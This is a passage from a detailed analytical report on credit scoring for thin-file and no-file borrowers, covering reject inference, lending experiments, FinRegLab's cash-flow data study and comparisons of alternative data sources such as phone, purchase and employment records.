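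It also assumes that the lender has approved at least some people of every kind. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this assumption is rarely reasonable, because the outcomes are never known for people whom everyone agrees to refuse. A lender that has never approved anyone without a file has nobody to compare the renter with.

Kozodoi and colleagues tried several versions on Monedo's data and tested each on the applicants approved without scoring. The last column shows the share of loans that would be bad if the lender approved the best-ranked 20 to 40 percent of applicants.

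| Treatment of refused applicants | AUC | Bad loans among those approved |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Assume that all would default | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Label each good or bad by predicted risk | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Give more weight to approved people who are typical of all applicants | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Kozodoi and colleagues' method | 0.817 | 22.1% |

One method discards the refused applicants who are least like anyone approved, labels only those whose outcomes a simple model predicts most confidently, retrains, and repeats. In simulations, it worked best when it labeled only about 3 to 9 percent of the refused applicants. So even the best version gains little, and only by leaving out the people the lender knows least about.

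The same guesses were more useful for testing a model than for training one. Kozodoi and colleagues drew a random outcome for each refused applicant, using the old score's estimate of their risk as the probability, and calculated the AUC for approved and refused applicants together. They repeated this many times and averaged the results, which cut the typical error in the estimated AUC from 0.12 to 0.01. They calculated that a lender could earn up to 2.1 cents more per dollar lent by using guesses in training, and up to 5.7 cents more by using their test to choose its approval rate. In their simulations, the test did better than the usual one even when they made the old score much less accurate.

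How a refused applicant repaid other lenders is better evidence than a guess. Blattner and Nelson judged refused mortgage applicants by how they repaid their other debts. This method assumes that people who repay one debt will repay another, and it doesn't work for anyone who has no other debts. The lender must also buy the records from a credit bureau, which some lenders can't realistically do, according to *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019).

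### Working out the best and worst cases

Without guessing, a lender can also calculate the range of default rates that its records allow. *Hidden Tails* (2026) gives the figures for 2012 applications to LendingClub, a US online lender. LendingClub refused 337,277 applications and made 53,367 loans with a known final outcome, of which 8,644 (16.2 percent) ended in default. The default rate for both groups together would be 2.2 percent if every refused applicant had repaid and 88.6 percent if every one had defaulted.

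That range is certain to contain the true rate, but it is far too wide to help anyone set a policy. Narrowing it requires an assumption. If refused applicants would default at least as often as approved ones, but no more than three times as often, the rate for the pool lies between 16 and 44 percent. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops this approach for cases where the decision-maker knew things that aren't in the records, and works out ranges for a model's measured performance. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets a single number instead of a range, but it needs the assumptions behind reject inference to do so.

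Bounds are most useful for working out how high the default rate among refused applicants would have to be before a plan fails. The lender in the telephone example breaks even at 100 defaults in 1,000 loans. It already knows of 10, so the 800 people it refused can add at most 90, a default rate of about 11 percent. Before approving everyone, it should ask whether the people its officer refused are likely to default only about twice as often as those the officer approved. A vendor that claims its model would approve more people can answer the same question.

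### Approving a few at random

A lender can learn how refused applicants repay without relying on any of these assumptions only by lending to some of them. Suppose it refuses 4,000 thin-file applicants a year and picks 400 of them by lottery for a loan. Of these, 48 (12 percent) default. The standard error is the square root of 0.12 × 0.88 / 400, or about 1.6 percentage points, and the 95 percent interval extends about twice that far on each side, from 8.8 to 15.2 percent.

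With $100 earned on a good loan and $900 lost on a bad one, the 352 good loans earn $35,200 and the 48 bad ones lose $43,200. The lender has lost $8,000, or $20 per loan, and still doesn't know whether the group's default rate is above or below its 10 percent cutoff. Narrowing the interval to two points on each side would take about 1,000 loans and cost about $20,000. If the true rate were 15 percent, the lender would lose an average of $50 per loan, but it would need only about 200 loans, costing about $10,000, to establish that the rate was above the cutoff. Groups near the cutoff are the most expensive to classify, although mistakes about them also cost the least.

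The 400 loans can also show how default rates differ between groups. Say 100 of the borrowers had bank statements showing steady income, and 6 of them defaulted, compared with 42 of the other 300. The steady-income group looks worth approving, but with so few cases its true default rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 12 percent. The lender can also test any model on its whole applicant pool by counting each lottery borrower as ten refused applicants. This only works if the 400 are chosen at random. If staff pick the applicants who seem most promising, their judgment becomes another unrecorded check.

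Even a small lottery may help. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Inclusive FinTech Lending via Contrastive Learning and Domain Adaptation*, studied an Asian micro-lending platform that approved every applicant for three weeks, which gave them outcomes for 5,999 loans. To simulate a lottery, they added the outcomes of a random 1 percent of these loans, about 60, to a model trained on the platform's earlier records. The model's AUC on the rest rose from 0.706 to 0.721. That is a large gain from so few loans, and a lender should see it repeated elsewhere before relying on it.

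Lenders can also make the experiment cheaper by limiting who enters it. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh, 2025) proposes approving some applicants below the cutoff but none below a lower floor, and adjusting both the floor and the share approved as evidence comes in. It also proposes offering some people a smaller loan first. This puts less money at risk but gives the lender less information, since someone may repay $200 on time and still default on $5,000. In the paper's model, full-size loans correct the lender's estimates faster, but under certain conditions they cost more. The paper tests the floor on simulated and existing data, not with a live lender. With a floor, the lender still doesn't learn how applicants below it would repay, and it can't place someone without a credit score above or below the floor until it finds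 another way to rank them.

### Approving everyone for three weeks

The most expensive remedy is to stop refusing applicants for a time. *The Value of Alternative Data in Credit Risk Prediction* (Lu, Zhang and Li, 2019) describes a Chinese microloan company that did this from December 2 to 22, 2017. The company normally approved 40 to 45 percent of applicants. For the experiment, it chose 40 percent of all applicants at random and approved them all, making one loan to each of 5,214 people.

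Of these loans, 59 percent defaulted, compared with 36 percent of the loans the company had approved in the ordinary way that September. If the people it would have approved in December defaulted at the same rate as the September borrowers, roughly three in four of those it would have refused defaulted and one in four repaid. The company lost an average of 729 RMB (about $109) per loan, or close to $570,000 in all. In September it had made about $11 per loan.

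For that money, the researchers could compare data sources without selection bias. They had conventional data such as income, education and loan history, along with online shopping records, phone data including app use and location, and posts on the social network Weibo. They trained models on two-thirds of the loans, ranked the remaining applicants by predicted risk, and added up the actual profit from lending to those ranked safest. They also trained models on the September borrowers alone, as most lenders would have to. The table shows the profit from approving the top 45 percent of the test applicants who used Weibo, or 243 loans.

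| Data used | Trained on approved borrowers only | Trained on all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 70,000 RMB | 92,800 RMB |
| All sources | 106,300 RMB | 118,400 RMB |

Training on approved borrowers reduced the company's profit by about a quarter with conventional data and about a tenth with all data sources. Richer data therefore made up for some of the missing outcomes. With all sources, the company would have earned more without the experiment than it could with the experiment and only conventional data. Some of the difference between the columns may be due to timing, since the approved borrowers were from September and the test applicants from December.

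The extra data also changed who got credit. Leaving out applicants chosen by more than one model, 57 percent of those picked with conventional data and biased training owned a home, compared with 34 percent of those picked with all sources and full training. The second group also had lower incomes, less education and homes in poorer cities. The company's usual approach had overrated homeowners and the well paid, and turned away poorer people who would have been profitable.

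But these comparisons hold the number of approvals fixed, so each newly approved applicant displaces another. If the approval rate can vary, profit peaks when the lender approves 50 percent of applicants using conventional data, or 45 percent using all sources. With the better data, a company seeking the most profit would have approved slightly fewer people, like the lender with the 13 percent cutoff in the earlier example.

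The 2023 journal version, *Profit vs. Equality*, found that phone data improved profit by 42 percent and financial inclusion by 23 percent, compared with 33 and 18 percent for social media data. Shopping data could make inclusion worse. The company's interest rates did not vary with risk, a limitation that could have affected the profit estimates, according to Carnegie Mellon's summary, *Assessing loan applicants' credit risk via smartphone activities helps improve financial inclusion* (2023). Some of the profit came from late-payment fines. If the company could approve only a fifth of applicants, it earned the most by choosing people likely to pay late but eventually repay in full.

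Profit and inclusion don't always rise together. *Profits and Social Impacts* (Athey, Fava and colleagues, 2026) studied lenders in three countries and found that the gain in profit from better targeting would fall by about half if the lenders had to keep roughly the same mix of borrower incomes. Still, the Chinese experiment is unusually good evidence, because most studies of new data, including one of credit card applicants in Mexico, have repayment data only for approved applicants.

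### Is it fair to lend to people expected to fail?

A lender learns something from an exploratory loan whether or not the borrower repays it, but a borrower who defaults is left with the debt. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) simulates a market in which each person's score, from 1 to 10, rises by one after a repaid loan, falls by one after a default, and doesn't change after a refusal. Real borrowers may also face fines and debt collectors. For someone with no credit file, a default on an exploratory loan could be the first thing a credit bureau records about them.

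Refusing everyone below the cutoff also does harm, because it shuts out people who would have repaid and leaves the lender unable to identify them. The weight of the objection depends mostly on how far below the cutoff the lender goes. In the lottery example, the lender accepts a 10 percent default rate in its ordinary business, so it would expect 40 defaults in 400 loans, and it got 48. Eight more defaults seem acceptable given that borrowers repaid 352 loans, provided they wanted the money and understood the terms. At the Chinese company, about three in four of the people it would normally have refused defaulted, and the company had reason to expect many of them to. A much smaller lottery would have exposed fewer people to that risk, but it would have compared the data sources less precisely.

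An applicant's consent isn't enough to make the loan fair, because the lender knows that its model predicts trouble with repayment and the applicant usually doesn't. A fair design would tell applicants this, keep the loans small, waive late fees, and stop lending to any group that is clearly failing to repay. These protections cost the lender money. Researchers who grant loans at random can also measure whether borrowers end up better off, which matters more to borrowers than how well the lender's model predicts repayment.

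Future applicants also gain from the experiment, which is an argument for sharing its cost. In Bouyamourn and Tolbert's model, a small subsidy or partial guarantee covers enough of the mainstream bank's possible losses for it to start lending to the group it had refused. Once the bank has seen enough repayments, it continues without help, and competition pushes down the subprime lender's rates. But Bouyamourn and Tolbert assume that the refused group is creditworthy, which in practice nobody knows until someone has funded the loans.

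## Testing whether a new data source lets more people in

A lender that knows how a fair sample of its applicants repaid can test a new data source on them. Companies that sell data usually offer a rise in AUC, or the number of people they can score, as proof that the data works. Neither figure measures how many more people would get loans, who they are, or whom the lender would start refusing.

### The test, step by step

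1. Fix the population. The lender decides whose access it wants to widen, such as everyone with a thin file or no file who applied last year, and keeps to the same people in every later step. The list has to include the people it refused.
2. Count how many of them have the new data. For cash-flow data, a person needs a bank account, enough history in it, and a willingness to share it.
3. Measure AUC with and without the new data, on cases held back from training and with the same type of model both times. Otherwise a vendor can compare an old formula with a new model and credit the data with the whole gain.
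4. Compare approvals at the same cutoff. This is fair only if both models' predictions match actual default rates, because a model that understates everyone's risk will approve more people without knowing anything more about them.
5. List the newly approved and the newly refused, and find out how people on both lists repay.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for each group of interest, such as people with no file or people on low incomes.

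Suppose 1,000 people with thin credit files apply to a lender that approves applicants whose predicted risk of default is below 10 percent, and its current model approves 300 of them. The lender adds cash-flow data, which it can get for 600 of the 1,000. Decisions for the other 400 stay the same. Among the 600, the new model approves 70 people whom the old one refused and refuses 50 whom the old one approved, so total approvals rise from 300 to 320. A vendor could truthfully advertise either the net gain of 20 approvals or the 70 people newly approved.

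Suppose 5 of the 70 newly approved applicants would default (7 percent), compared with 9 of the 50 newly rejected (18 percent). If the lender's cutoff is a 10 percent default risk, it gains from the swap. But 65 people who would repay gain a loan, and 41 who would have repaid lose one. If the 41 are mostly young renters and the 65 are mostly homeowners who had let their credit cards lapse, the lender has approved more people but made things worse for those it meant to help.

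The lender can look up the 9 defaults because it lent to those 50 people under the old model. It refused the 70, so it has no record of whether they would have repaid. This problem, known as selective labels, makes the people the data should help the hardest to check.

In *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of bank statements from small firms in Malaysia, researchers trained a model on approved applicants and used it to score the refused ones. None of the refused firms came out as low risk. The researchers took this as evidence that the refusals were sound, although the model had learned nothing about how refused firms repay. If its scores are right anyway, using the model would not widen access to credit, since a lender that accepted only low-risk firms would approve none of those it had refused.

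### Why a higher AUC need not mean more loans

AUC counts every pair of a defaulter and a repayer, however far both are from the lender's cutoff. Suppose the old model gives Fay a 20 percent chance of default and Gus 30 percent, and then Fay defaults and Gus repays. A new model that swaps the two predictions ranks the pair correctly, so its AUC is higher, but a lender that refuses anyone with more than a 5 percent chance of default would refuse both of them under either model. Data that mainly separates high-risk people from very high-risk people can therefore raise AUC noticeably without leading to any new loans.

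Better data can also reduce approvals in a group whose average risk is under the cutoff, as it did for the earlier lender with a 13 percent cutoff.

For the same reason, a bad model can approve more people than a good one. If 2 percent of applicants default and the cutoff is 3 percent, a model with no information predicts 2 percent for everyone and approves them all.

### How FinRegLab tested cash-flow data

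In July 2025, FinRegLab, a US nonprofit that studies new lending technology, published one of the most thorough public tests of this kind, with funding from JPMorgan Chase and Capital One. It is the study in which Zhao and Cochran used 3 percent as a mainstream lender's cutoff. They wanted to separate the effect of new data from that of machine learning, since lenders often adopt the two together.

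Zhao and Cochran used records from a national credit bureau joined to bank-account histories from a data aggregator, a company that collects people's account data for other financial services to use. Everyone in the dataset had opened a credit account between April 2018 and March 2019. The researchers chose these dates to keep the pandemic out of the results. They counted a default if, within a year, the new account fell 90 days behind or ended in a write-off, repossession, foreclosure or bankruptcy.

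They turned the bank histories into 1,976 measures, such as typical monthly income and spending, days with a negative balance, and time since the last overdraft. To avoid counting transfers between a person's own accounts as income, they removed pairs of equal amounts that left one account and entered another within three days.

They then built models with four sets of data: bureau records, cash-flow data, both together, and cash-flow data with a conventional credit score. For each set, they built one model with logistic regression, the traditional kind of scoring formula, and one with XGBoost, a machine-learning method that uses decision trees, like Blattner and Nelson's strongest model. They tested all eight models on 107,789 cases not used to build them, of which 2,468 ended in default.

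For the count in step 2, Zhao and Cochran started with 750,266 cases. A person who opened accounts in different months could appear more than once. They dropped 2,588 cases for lack of a credit score, 90,342 because the bank data was too poor, and 232,790 because the data didn't include six months of history from what they called a primary checking account. That left 57 percent of the cases. To qualify as primary, an account needed at least two deposits, five payments and $500 in total payments in every 31-day period. An account whose only deposit was a monthly paycheck would not qualify.

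Some of these people had probably linked an account other than their main one, and a lender could ask them to link the main one instead. Still, although everyone in the dataset had a bank account, more than two in five cases had no usable history.

Zhao and Cochran adjusted each model's predictions to fit the default rates in the test cases, so that the cutoffs would be comparable. They applied cutoffs of 3, 5 and 7 percent, meant to represent mainstream, near-prime and subprime lenders. Their sample leaned towards people with good scores, so they weighted the approval results to match the scores of people opening accounts nationally.

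### Small gains from the data, larger ones from the model

These are the main results at the 3 percent cutoff. The last column gives the share of all eventual defaulters whom each model would have approved.

| Data and method | AUC | Approved | Defaulters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau data, traditional formula | 0.865 | 65.2% | 12.4% |
| Bureau and cash-flow data, traditional formula | 0.868 | 65.7% | 13.1% |
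| Bureau data, machine learning | 0.883 | 67.7% | 11.2% |
| Bureau and cash-flow data, machine learning | 0.885 | 68.2% | 11.8% |

Adding cash-flow data to the traditional formula raises AUC by 0.003, switching to machine learning raises it by 0.018, and doing both raises it by 0.020. Approvals rise by 0.5, 2.5 and 3.0 percentage points respectively. All of these gains are statistically significant, but a lender that could afford only one change would do better to keep its old data and replace the formula. (Zhao and Cochran let the machine-learning models use as many variables as possible, and many banks allow far fewer, so a bank might gain less.)

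AUC can rise while approvals fall, as happened with the models that started from a credit score. Adding cash-flow data to the score with machine learning raised AUC from 0.866 to 0.872. At a 5 percent cutoff, approvals fell from 75.5 to 73.9 percent, and the share of defaulters approved fell from 21.8 to 19.4 percent. Adding the same data with the traditional formula raised AUC slightly less, to 0.870, but approvals rose to 75.8 percent.

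The weakest machine-learning model, which used only cash-flow data and had an AUC of 0.799, approved the most applicants at the 3 percent cutoff, 68.7 percent. It also approved roughly twice as many eventual defaulters as the machine-learning models that had bureau data. A vendor could cite the 68.7 percent approval rate as evidence of inclusion, but the rate is high mostly because the model is poor at distinguishing future defaulters from other applicants.

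Zhao and Cochran calculate that a 4 percent rise in approvals, roughly what machine learning produced, would mean about two million more credit cards and 152,000 more mortgages a year. These figures probably overstate the gain in access. Everyone in the study had opened an account with some lender, so a new approval often means that a cautious lender would now accept someone who could already borrow elsewhere. That could still save the person a lot of interest, but it doesn't help anyone who couldn't borrow at all.

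### Who gained and who lost

Zhao and Cochran report totals, so readers cannot tell how many people moved in each direction when a model changed. Their results for separate groups provide some of the missing information.

Approval rates rose most for people with recent credit trouble, meaning a payment 60 days late in the past six months or something worse, such as a write-off, in the past two years. At a 3 percent cutoff, the traditional formula with bureau data approved 8.5 percent of them. Cash-flow data raised this to 9.6 percent, machine learning to 13.1 percent, and both together to 15.0 percent. There is plenty of data about these people, nearly all of it bad, so their gains are weak evidence about people with sparse records. Every model approved about 90 percent of people with no serious missed payments.

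Approvals of Black and Hispanic applicants rose from 56.7 to 60.7 percent with both changes, and approvals of White applicants rose from 69.0 to 71.9 percent, so the gap narrowed by about a point. Machine learning accounted for the narrowing. With cash-flow data alone the gap widened slightly, from 12.3 to 12.9 points. (The bureau inferred race and ethnicity from names and addresses.)

The results by income are less reassuring. Zhao and Cochran classed people as low-to-moderate-income if their linked accounts had received $51,000 or less over the past year.

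| At a 3% cutoff | Lower-income AUC | Lower-income approved | Lower-income defaulters approved | Everyone else approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau data, traditional formula | 0.818 | 40.3% | 6.7% | 69.9% |
| Bureau and cash-flow data, traditional formula | 0.822 | 38.5% | 5.6% | 70.8% |
| Bureau data, machine learning | 0.843 | 43.0% | 5.9% | 72.3% |
| Bureau and cash-flow data, machine learning | 0.849 | 42.0% | 5.4% | 73.1% |

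With either method, cash-flow data improved the ranking of lower-income people but reduced their approvals. In the machine-learning models, it raised their AUC by 0.006, compared with 0.002 for everyone else, yet their approval rate fell by about one percentage point while everyone else's rose by about as much. The fall was larger when the lender started from a credit score, from 41.4 to 38.2 percent at the 3 percent cutoff, and from 63.5 to 57.1 percent at the 7 percent cutoff with machine learning.

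Adding cash-flow data to the traditional formula raises the overall approval rate by half a percentage point, but it also shifts approvals from lower-income to higher-income applicants. The figures imply that, for every 10,000 applicants, about 80 more higher-income people and about 28 fewer lower-income people are approved.

Zhao and Cochran say in their summary of the study that performance improved for every group and that far fewer lower-income defaulters got approval. Both statements are true, but the summary leaves out the full study's finding that fewer lower-income people got approval overall.

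### Why approvals fell for lower-income people

Zhao and Cochran explain this by comparing the share of applicants each model would refuse at every possible cutoff. A more accurate model puts more people at very low risk and more at very high risk, so when these shares are plotted against the cutoff, the two models' curves cross. A lender that switches to the better model approves more people if its cutoff is well below the crossing and fewer if it is well above. Near the crossing, it approves about as many but chooses them more accurately. Zhao and Cochran conclude that for lower-income people, even the 3 percent cutoff was above the crossing.

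This describes the result well but doesn't fully explain it. About 5 percent of lower-income people in the sample defaulted, so their average risk was above the 3 percent cutoff. By the rough rule from the earlier examples, better information should have led to more approvals for them.

This is probably because bureau records leave out income. The bureau-only model predicts the same risk for a lower-income applicant and a better-off one with identical credit records. If the lower-income applicant is riskier, that prediction is too low, and cash-flow data raises it. Bakker and colleagues found this kind of difference for people from low-income families. The old model was biased in lower-income people's favor, and the new data removed some of that bias.

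The usual check for bias, comparing predicted and actual default rates by income, would test this explanation. Zhao and Cochran don't make that comparison, and they adjusted the predictions once for the whole sample rather than separately for each income group. Their income groups also have some errors, because a person who linked only one of several accounts would look poorer than they were.

Whatever the cause, Zhao and Cochran see approving a smaller share of defaulters as a benefit, since people who default face debt collection and damaged credit. The size of that benefit can be estimated for 10,000 lower-income applicants. At the sample's default rate of 5 percent, about 500 of them would default. The traditional formula with bureau data approves about 4,030 people, 34 of whom default. With cash-flow data it approves about 3,850, and 28 default. That is 177 fewer loans and 6 fewer defaults,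 so about 171 of the lost loans would have gone to people who repaid. If the true default rate were twice as high, the new data would prevent about 11 defaults, and the other 166 lost loans would still have been repaid.

A lender with a 3 percent cutoff has good reason to turn these people down, because as a group they default slightly more often than that. But a lender that bought the data to reach lower-income borrowers would have done better using machine learning on the bureau data it already had. That raised lower-income borrowers' approvals by 2.7 points and let through fewer defaulters.

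### The people the study could not measure

People with little or no credit history are most often named as the beneficiaries of cash-flow data, but the study provides almost no evidence about them. Its dataset included only people who already had a loan, because that loan linked their bank data to their credit file. It contained about 2,000 people without a score under the most widely used models and about 3,000 who had a score but no more than two credit accounts. About 2 percent of cases ended in default, so each group might contain only 50 to 100 defaulters, with fewer in the test cases. Zhao and Cochran judged that any results for these groups would be unreliable and left them out.

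They believe cash-flow data would have done better with more of these people in the sample, though they say they can't be sure. This is reasonable, because a bank history adds little to a thick credit file but is most of what a lender has to go on for someone with no file. The models that used cash-flow data alone ranked the general sample moderately well, so the data does contain a usable signal. FinRegLab's *Sharpening the Focus* (2025), a study of small-business lending, found particularly large gains in prediction for owners with low credit scores whose firms were less than five years old. That is encouraging, but those owners had credit scores and firms with a trading record, and better prediction may not raise approvals.

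The lower-income results are a reason for caution. If people with no file turn out to be riskier than a lender now assumes, cash-flow data could lower their approvals too. That seems less likely where lenders already refuse everyone with no file, because approvals there can't fall any further.

Zhao and Cochran also estimate that 18 to 40 million adults without robust credit histories have bank data that a model could score. They start from the old total of 50 million people without a score. With the corrected total of 32 million and their more generous assumption, that about 80 percent have usable accounts, the estimate is about 26 million. It falls to about 15 million if every adult without a bank account is among the 32 million.

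### Tests on stand-ins

Because few datasets contain many people with thin files, researchers sometimes use substitutes, which can make a test look much more relevant than it is.

Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, tested a model on a household survey of 23,524 people in Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda. The survey had no credit files, so they defined "thin file" as the bottom quarter of an index of education, phone access and formal employment. It had no loan data either, so the model predicted whether each person owned a bank account.

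For the "thin-file" group, their model raised AUC from 0.782 to 0.840 compared with a traditional formula, about four times the gain for the whole sample. But the index that defines the group measures disadvantage rather than a lack of credit records. The renter with no file might fall well outside the group because she has a degree, a phone and a steady job, while a farmer without schooling could be in it despite having repaid a dozen small loans. The AUC estimates are also imprecise because only 2.4 percent of the test group's 1,559 people, about 37, owned an account. The 95 percent intervals for the two AUCs (0.70 to 0.85 and 0.77 to 0.91) overlap heavily.

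Kanziga and colleagues state that owning an account is different from repaying a loan, and that their model gains by reweighting the same survey answers rather than by adding information. They are mainly interested in which groups get decisions that a lender can explain, and the study is useful for that. A vendor who cited it as proof that alternative data works for people with thin files would be misusing it.

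In *Credit Risk Estimation with Non-Financial Features*, Denknalbant, Sezdi and Kutlu (2026) created 100,000 synthetic residents of Istanbul using official statistics, hand-written rules and OpenAI's o3 language model. Adding ten alternative items, including phone purchases, rent and online shopping, to models that had only basic facts such as age, job and income raised AUC by about 0.013. They concluded that a lender that now refuses everyone without a credit file could approve about 14 of every 100 such applicants without raising its loss rate.

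The researchers decided which invented people would default by applying seven rules, which used factors such as how often a person replaced their phone, how much of their income went on rent, and how erratically they shopped. They then tested whether data on phones, rent and shopping helped to predict default. Adding that data was almost certain to improve the model, because the model was recovering rules the researchers had written. The result would be the same even if real people's phone habits had nothing to do with repayment.

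The best model with only the basic facts reached an AUC of 0.952, which is a warning sign, because a conventional credit score reached only 0.866 on real borrowers in Zhao and Cochran's study. Real people lose jobs and fall ill in ways that no list of facts predicts, so a buyer who sees an AUC above 0.95 for a new loan should ask where the repayment results came from.

The credit-risk team at Hayat Finans, a Turkish lender, reviewed Denknalbant and colleagues' synthetic dataset and approved it for research. Such a review can catch unrealistic combinations of income and rent, but it can't supply missing repayment results. Synthetic applicants are useful for checking that software runs and for sharing a method when secrecy laws keep real files private. To find out whether phone data predicts default in Istanbul, someone has to compare it with how real borrowers there repaid.

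## Choosing among purchase, phone and employment data

Lenders have tried several kinds of extra data on real borrowers, including delivery orders in Mexico, shop receipts in Peru, phone records in India, and degrees and job histories in the United States. No study compares all of these on the same people, so anyone choosing among them has to compare results from different countries. For each study, they need to know whether the people lacked a credit score, what data the researchers added, what those data improved, and whether anyone got a loan because of them.

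### Who already had a score

Most research on alternative data covers people who already have a credit score. Chioda, Gertler and colleagues (2024), in *FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History*, compared their study with 22 others and counted 16 in which every borrower had a score.

Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael (2022), in *Invisible Primes*, studied one such group, the customers of Upstart, a US online lending platform that uses education and employment data. (Carmichael works for Upstart.) From records of more than 900,000 loans, they kept the 770,523 whose borrowers had a credit score. The average borrower had a score of 653 and 18 accounts on file, which is not a thin file. Their "invisible primes" are people with low scores and short histories who are nonetheless unlikely to default. The Federal Reserve's *Consumer & Community Context* (2025) treats invisible primes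 and the credit invisible as separate groups. The renter with no file is credit invisible, so the Upstart results are weak evidence about her.

Chioda and colleagues took a random sample of 686,277 people in Mexico who had no credit score and applied for a card from RappiCard between November 2020 and November 2022. RappiCard is a credit card venture between Rappi, a delivery app, and the bank Banorte. It used simple hand-written rules to issue cards to 136,062 of these applicants. The cardholders had a median age of 23, and three quarters were 26 or under. They also needed an account with the app, and only 24 percent of Mexican mobile phone users had any delivery app in early 2023. A 34-year-old without a credit score who cooks at home would therefore be unusual in this dataset.

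Two studies include people both with and without credit scores. *Who Benefits from Alternative Data for Credit Scoring?* (Lee, Yang and Anderson, 2026) used data from a company in Peru that owns both shops and a credit card business. None of the 46,039 card applicants in the study had an overdue loan. According to Rice Business' *How Shopping Data Could Reshape the Credit Score System*, 38 percent had no credit history. *Using Grocery Data for Credit Decisions* (Lee, Yang and Anderson, 2024) covered 30,089 cardholders in an unnamed Asian country, about half of them without a score.

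### What each source adds to a prediction

Chioda and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on 123,042 RappiCard customers who had used their card and held it for at least four months. They counted a payment more than 60 days late as a default. The model's AUC was 0.752. To measure what each source contributed, they removed one source at a time, retrained the model, and recorded how far the AUC fell. In later slides, they repeated this with about 155,000 cards, counting only defaults in a card's first 12 months.

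| Data removed | Fall in AUC, 2024 paper (from 0.752) | Fall in AUC, later slides (from 0.796) |
|---|---|---|
| Device and email traces | 0.044 | 0.124 |
| Delivery orders | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| Credit bureau's area-based score, and any short credit history | 0.016 | 0.006 |
| Score bought from a phone-data company | 0.009 | not listed |
| Neighborhood statistics | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The device and email traces include the type of phone, its operating system, the email provider and how the customer reached the app. The researchers also put gender in this group. The lender receives most of this with the application, at almost no cost. An expensive phone may predict repayment because it is a proxy for income, so the data can also be a proxy for things a lender isn't supposed to use.

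These figures understate the value of any source that overlaps with another. Neighborhood statistics add only 0.001 because the credit bureau's score for people without a history is already built from facts about where they live. A lender without that score might find neighborhood data more useful.

Device traces ranked first in both columns, but their contribution almost tripled from one to the other, while that of delivery orders barely changed. A lender could reasonably consider device data worth testing, but it shouldn't count on a gain of either size.

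Berg, Burg and colleagues (2020) found a similar result among online borrowers in Germany, 94 percent of whom had a score. They used the same kind of website traces, plus details of how customers typed. Combined with the score, the traces gave an AUC of 0.734, according to Chioda and colleagues' comparison.

Phone records have the least consistent results. In India, Agarwal, Alok and colleagues (2023) studied a lender that used phone data and call logs along with bank statements and salary slips. The AUC was 0.738 for applicants with a credit history and 0.674 for those without one. The model for the first group also had credit bureau data, so the gap doesn't prove that phone records work worse for people without a history. It does show that the other data did not make up for the missing credit history.

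Björkegren and Grissen (2020) used call logs and texts to predict who would repay small advances of phone credit in a South American country, and found no such gap between people with and without a credit history. The AUC was 0.719 for the 15 percent with no credit history and 0.708 for everyone else, even with bureau data included. Phone habits may predict phone debts better than other debts. In the Chinese experiment where a company approved everyone for three weeks, phone data raised profit more than social media data did, but in Mexico a purchased phone score added only 0.009 to the AUC.

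Sales claims for phone data can be much bolder. *Risk, Data, Alignment* describes a launch event in Kenya for a credit score that combined bureau records with phone metadata and text-message logs. The presenter said it beat three standard scores, without naming them, "by orders of magnitude". If the measure was AUC, the claim is impossible, because a perfect model has an AUC of 1 and even a mediocre rival would have 0.7.

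Di Maggio and colleagues first predicted default among Upstart's borrowers with a traditional formula that used more than 1,400 credit-report variables, the borrower's income and the loan amount. Its AUC was about 0.60. Adding education, type of job, industry, loan purpose and device raised the AUC to 0.64, and switching to Upstart's machine-learning model raised it to 0.66. The average predicted chance of default was 22 percent, and education alone could move a borrower's prediction by as much as 4.2 percentage points, type of job by 2.8 and device by 4.7.

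So the data accounted for about two thirds of Upstart's gain, whereas in Zhao and Cochran's test of bank-account data the model mattered far more than the data. The journal version of *Invisible Primes* suggests a reason. For people with thin files and low scores, the gains came mainly from the extra data, while a more sophisticated model helped more where the credit report was fuller. Zhao and Cochran's sample, unlike Upstart's, was skewed towards people with good scores. Lenders should probably improve the model first if most of their customers have thick files, and look for extra data first if most of their applicants have thin ones.

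AUCs are a poor way to choose between these studies. Upstart's 0.66 isn't directly comparable with the 0.88 that Zhao and Cochran reached, because Di Maggio and colleagues calculated it on loans that Upstart had agreed to make. The model had already removed the applicants who were easiest to recognize as bad risks, leaving people who were harder to tell apart. Chioda and colleagues also warn that AUCs vary with the default rate. A study can still show how much its AUC rose when researchers added data for the same people.

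The same filtering can make a traditional credit score look useless. Among Upstart's borrowers, people with a score of 620 defaulted about as often as people with 660. But Upstart approved applicants at 620 only if their other data looked good, so its borrowers at 620 were probably safer than most people with that score. Among applicants whom Upstart disqualified, the score still predicted default, and those at 700 were about 5 percentage points less likely to default on a credit card than those at 620.

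### How much data is enough

People with little data at credit bureaus may also have little data with shops and apps. Chioda and colleagues divided RappiCard customers into fifths by how many delivery orders they had made before applying, and trained a separate model for each fifth.

| Orders before applying | AUC |
|---|---|
| 2 or fewer | 0.707 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.739 |
| 6 to 12 | 0.742 |
| 12 to 27 | 0.759 |
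| 27 or more | 0.777 |

The later slides show a wider range, from 0.741 for the fifth with the fewest orders to 0.850 for the fifth with the most, though the middle fifth did slightly worse than the one below it.

Orders can't contribute much to predictions for customers who have placed two or fewer. A model for the whole sample with no delivery data reached 0.724, so most of the 0.707 presumably comes from device traces and the other sources. Predictions may be better for customers with long order histories because each additional order helps, or because frequent customers are easier to predict for other reasons, such as having steadier incomes. To test this, a lender could delete all but two of each frequent customer's orders from the data and see how much the predictions worsen. If they barely change, waiting for newcomers to place more orders won't help.

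Shopping data also becomes less useful as a credit history builds up. In their grocery study, Lee and colleagues tried to predict which cardholders would default after missing a payment. Grocery data helped when a new customer missed the first bill. After that it added little, because the card company's own record of the customer's spending already predicted default very well.

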